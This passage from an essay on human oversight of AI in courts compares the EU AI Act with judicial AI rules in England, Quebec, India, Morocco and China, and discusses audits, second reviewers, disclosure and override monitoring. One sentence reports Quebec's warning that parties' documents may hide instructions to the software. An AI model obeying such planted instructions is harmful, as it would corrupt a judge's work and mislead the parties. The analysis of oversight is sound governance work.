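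*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer more precisely, as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An overseer need not take part in every decision, and someone who clicks "approve" on every output without real judgment does not qualify. The definition is a scholarly proposal, not the wording of the Act, but it points to a real gap, because a judge could approve every draft while nobody in the court was monitoring how the software behaved.

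*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional methods cannot easily test compliance with a requirement that oversight be effective. For example, an inspector with a checklist can confirm that the screen has a "reject" button, but not whether a judge with twenty cases that day would use it.

### Court rules in England, Quebec and elsewhere

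The judiciary of England and Wales published a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 9 October. It guides the senior judges who work with the court service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives separate advice to individual judges.

According to Legal Cheek, a legal news site, the statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. It bars AI tools from deciding a case or displacing the judge's reasoning. A central steering group alone oversees the development, testing and deployment of tools, so the English approach combines review by the judge with institutional control.

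"Verify" can mean very different amounts of work. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. A judge can meet that standard for a short passage on familiar law, but to meet it for a chronology drawn from forty pages of messages, she has to read the messages.

Quebec's courts are much more restrictive. In their joint guidelines of 31 August 2026, the *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, they advise judges not to use generative AI to do legal reasoning, assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome, or draft any part of the reasons. Some of the wording is absolute, but the courts describe everything in the document as a recommendation.

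The guidelines allow some secondary uses, depending on the kind of selection involved. Software may help to report what someone said or wrote, and in what order, if the judge can check it at the source, but only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. The table applies this distinction and the AI Act's categories to the software in Penney's claim.

| Output | EU AI Act | Quebec's guidelines |
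|---|---|---|
| File summary | Probably high-risk | Acceptable if the judge has already identified the facts, or if it only describes a document |
| Legal research | High-risk | Acceptable within a specific document; a search across many judgments is not clearly covered |
| Hearing transcript | Unclear | Not recommended until the courts have evaluated a tool |
| Draft judgment | High-risk | Not recommended, even if the judge reviews it |

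Penney's chronology would fail the Quebec test because the software selected the events. The guidelines would rule out uploading her file in any case, since they exclude confidential or identifying data and say that no approved, secure tool is yet available in every court. They also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the software, and that checking may use up the time saved.

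The annex includes a self-check on anchoring, in which the judge considers whether she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using the output as a starting point for her reasons, and recorded her earlier thinking. The self-check resembles the answer-first designs that reduced over-reliance in experiments, but judges are not required to use it.

The High Court of Gujarat, in India, goes further and bars AI from writing or substantially composing a judgment, even if a judge reviews it afterwards, according to The New Indian Express' *Gujarat HC announces new AI policy*. AI may not organise evidence there either. By contrast, iAfrica's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* describes a circular that lets judges use AI to search precedents and summarise documents, as long as they check every law and precedent against official sources.

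China's highest court also insists that only judges bear responsibility. Its president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role in trials, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). The court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI already stated this principle. Yet judges in Shenzhen use software to write the reasons for their decisions, which Quebec advises against. Although the courts agree about who is responsible, they disagree about whether review can make the software's reasons the judge's own.

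International guidance allows either answer. In December 2025, UNESCO issued guidelines for courts and tribunals, and the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted its *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative pour les tribunaux* (2025). Both are advisory. The commission has long held that judicial AI should remain "under user control". AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, the outline of a Dutch research project, explains that this requires informed, autonomous users who can review both an automated decision and the data behind it.

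### Why oversight may be too large a task for the judge

In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) concludes that overseeing high-risk decision support is too big a job for judges alone. She examined the option of an EU court naming the judges who use a tool as its overseers under the AI Act, considering their responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases. She proposes another way of involving judges, which she argues would satisfy the Act and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

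A judge sees one case at a time, but some faults are visible only across many. Suppose the software wrongly recommends rejecting 3% of valid claims in general, but 6% of those from people who need an interpreter. A judge who handles 50 valid claims a year from such people would expect to see three wrong recommendations instead of one or two. Even at the ordinary rate of 3%, she would see three or more in about one year out of five, so three would not alarm her. Forty such judges together handle 2,000 of these claims. Someone who identified the errors and added them up would expect to find about 120 instead of 60, a difference far too large to be chance.

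A judge also lacks some of the powers needed for oversight. She can reject a draft, but she usually cannot inspect the training data, change the search index or switch the software off for her colleagues. She may also be prone to selective adherence, which Banks also considers, where people follow advice that fits what they already believe and ignore advice that doesn't, and she is badly placed to notice this in herself.

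The AlgoSoc outline also warns that if each judge oversees the tool in her own way, similar litigants may receive different treatment, and the court loses the consistency it hoped to gain from the software.

*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) argues that judges should not carry sole responsibility for systems they may not fully control. It proposes moving responsibility to institutions, with dedicated bodies overseeing how people design the software and review its output.

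An institution would be better at finding the interpreter problem, but it would not have found Penney's message of 25 January, because somebody still had to read her file. This objection therefore supports adding oversight above the judge but not removing the judge's own review. It also matters less for a court that uses AI only to polish wording than for one that uses it to draft every judgment.

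### Why assistance may be no safer than delegation

Rules such as England's are based on the assumption that software is safer when it assists a judge than when it makes the decision. Some legal scholars reject this as a general principle. They argue that people and software may have complementary strengths, but that combining them can also combine their weaknesses.

Courts tend to give software the tasks that people do badly, such as searching thousands of pages for a pattern, and these are also the tasks where people are least able to notice a mistake. Reviewers tend to become less vigilant when a system seldom fails, and they can lose skills they no longer practise. On this view, a judge who at first used software to help decide cases may end up signing the software's output, although nobody chose to delegate the decision.

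Delegation by drift may be worse than open delegation. To let software decide parking appeals, a legislature would have to pass a law, and it would probably demand strict tests. A court that buys an "assistant" can accept weaker tests because it expects the judge to catch the errors. Suppose a court would let software decide alone only if it erred in at most 3% of cases, but accepts a 10% error rate in an assistant because it expects judges to catch 80% of the mistakes. If they do, 2% of decisions will be wrong. If they catch only 40%, 6% will be wrong, which is twice the court's limit for software working alone.

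As a remedy, these critics propose that the court list the tasks that make up a case and assign each one either to software or to a person. Once the court has tested the software on them, it could handle tasks that never needed a judge's skills, such as sorting filings or putting a finished judgment into the court's template. If the software's work can't be separated from the person's, as in a jointly written analysis, the court would have to assign the whole task to one of them, even if that means banning AI from it.

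This proposal makes delegation visible, but it doesn't remove the need for review, because the output of one task becomes the input of the next. If Penney's court delegated transcription, an error like "did" for "didn't" would still reach the judge's findings. The parties could correct the transcript while they remembered the hearing, but that would still be human review, done by them instead of the judge.

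Law students in the Los Angeles debt experiment did better with the assistant than without it, so the evidence also doesn't support the strongest form of the argument, that working together makes both people and AI perform worse. But the students did barely better than the assistant alone, which fits the critics' claim that courts expect too much from human reviewers. Whether assistance helps probably depends on the task and on how easily a reviewer can check the work, so a blanket rule for or against it is hard to defend.

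### The reply that somebody must answer for a judgment

Defenders of the judge's role answer that catching errors is only part of her job. A state exercises its power over Penney and Dunmore Joinery through a person it has appointed. A decision by software or a committee of auditors would not be a judgment in law, however accurate it was. A Quebec court annulled a Montreal arbitrator's award on similar grounds, finding that he had delegated his authority. Some scholars also read a right to a human judge into the fair-trial guarantees of the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

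A judge's responsibility also has practical effects. An appeal court can examine her reasons, and a disciplinary body can ask her how she reached them. Under Quebec's guidelines, "No error can be attributed to the tool used" (translation by Global News).

The duty to give reasons also limits what a judge can decide, because she has to reconsider any result for which she cannot write a lawful reason. Software that can write a fluent reason for almost any outcome weakens this limit. This is a good argument for Quebec's advice against AI-drafted reasons, and a problem for workflows in which the judge decides and the software then writes the justification.

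The reply shows that a judge is necessary, but not that her review is effective. Blaming her for an error she had no realistic chance of seeing does little to prevent the next one. TechDispatch (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a person should not serve to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. A court could be tempted to do that if blaming a careless judge was easier than paying to replace a faulty tool.

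The two positions are compatible for most purposes. The judge can decide the case and take responsibility for the decision, while an institution is responsible for the tool she was given. The positions conflict when the institution's control of the tool becomes control of her decisions, for example if it requires her to use the software or to justify every departure from it.

### A second reviewer and an institutional audit

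Those who doubt that one judge can oversee the software might want a second person to check the judge's work. The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification (such as matching faces in a crowd), not for judicial tools. A court could reserve a second reviewer for serious cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adjusting oversight to the stakes, with case-by-case human control when a case exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable people.

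The gain from a second reviewer depends on how independently the two work. If each catches 60% of the errors that reach her, together they catch 84%. If the second relaxes because the first has approved the draft, and catches only 20% of what is left, the total is 68%. The second reviewer should therefore see the file before learning the first judge's conclusion. She should only be able to raise problems, because the authority to decide the case belongs to the judge assigned to it.

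An institutional audit would examine the tool and the review process together. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, has proposed requiring public bodies to write a justification before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The justification would include evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could examine it before the algorithm was approved. Before buying the software, Penney's court would have to publish how many planted errors its judges caught. An institution determined to buy the tool could still write a contrived justification, but the public would be able to read it.

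The auditors need the power to suspend a tool, since a critical report alone may change nothing. They should also be separate from the people who promote it. England's steering group oversees both development and deployment, which helps it act quickly on a complaint but may make it reluctant to stop a project it has supported. Judges should have a strong role in any auditing body, because an audit run by a ministry could give the government influence over courts that hear claims against it. Under the AI Act, the authorities enforcing it must not interfere with the independence of judges acting in a judicial capacity.

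The critics who want to separate tasks would also have auditors check from time to time whether tasks reserved for judges had gradually shifted to the software, for instance by comparing signed reasons with the software's drafts. A growing overlap would be a reason to look more closely, though it would not prove that judges had stopped thinking.

### Disclosure to the parties and access to logs

Penney cannot challenge a software mistake if she doesn't know that software was used. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base rights to an explanation of judicial AI on the value of contestation, a party's ability to dispute what affects her. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right, with some exceptions, to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions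 with legal effects.

Quebec's guidelines do not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI. In the self-check, judges consider only whether the use would harm public confidence if it were disclosed. However, the guidelines advise judges not to use AI to obtain outside information or analysis that might influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to argue about it. This would help even where a court keeps its drafts private. The Montreal arbitrator relied on authorities that neither side had cited, and a party who had seen the list beforehand could have searched for them.

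A useful disclosure would come before the hearing and list the tasks the software performed, the version the court used and the documents the software processed. The statement "A judge reviews all AI output" gives a party much less information and may reassure her more than it should. The court could let her correct the chronology, as the American Arbitration Association does with its summaries, and still keep the draft judgment confidential.

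Logs raise a harder question, because they can reveal a judge's deliberations. Different people need different parts of them:

| Who asks | What they need | What the court should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| The parties | Documents read, failed conversions, software version, sources retrieved | Drafts, and the judge's first view |
| Auditors | Outputs, edits and reasons, without the judge's name | Her identity, unless they suspect misconduct |
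| The supplier | Technical faults and approved examples of errors | Case files and identifiable edits |
| The appeal court | The record of what the software contributed, if a party raises a serious challenge | Unrelated notes and drafts |

This division favours keeping records of a judge's thinking secret and disclosing records of the machine's operation. The two can overlap in practice, since a retrieved case may reveal what the judge was considering. Article 26 requires courts to keep logs for six months, but an appeal can take longer. A court should therefore keep the log at least until the time for appealing has passed and any appeal has ended.

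### Judicial independence and monitored overrides

An audit of human review has to examine what judges did with the software's output, and this creates a new way to pressure them. Suppose one judge changes 25% of drafts in a court where the average is 10%. That rate doesn't show whether her changes were right, but if her superiors see only the percentage, she has an incentive to move towards 10%. A judge who changes 2% would attract no attention if the court treated frequent changes as the only sign of trouble.

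*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes authority among its principles of oversight, meaning that overriding a system does not harm a person's career where the institution measures output. It also notes that monitoring needs a signal that distinguishes bad actions from unusual ones. An override rate does not distinguish them. A court could instead have independent judges examine a random sample of both accepted and changed drafts. If they examined only changed drafts, judges who disliked being checked would have a reason to accept drafts unchanged.

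The people who see these results should have no part in promotion, discipline or the assignment of cases. Each judge could see her own results in private, while the court publishes totals for each task and type of error. In a court with only three judges, totals would do little to conceal individual results, so several small courts would have to combine their figures.

Removing override rates from personnel files will not be enough if the court still ranks judges by the number of cases they close. Rejecting a draft takes longer than accepting it, so the ranking would still penalise judges for overrides. The court could avoid this by allowing time for review when it sets workloads, and by letting a judge decline to use the software without giving a reason.
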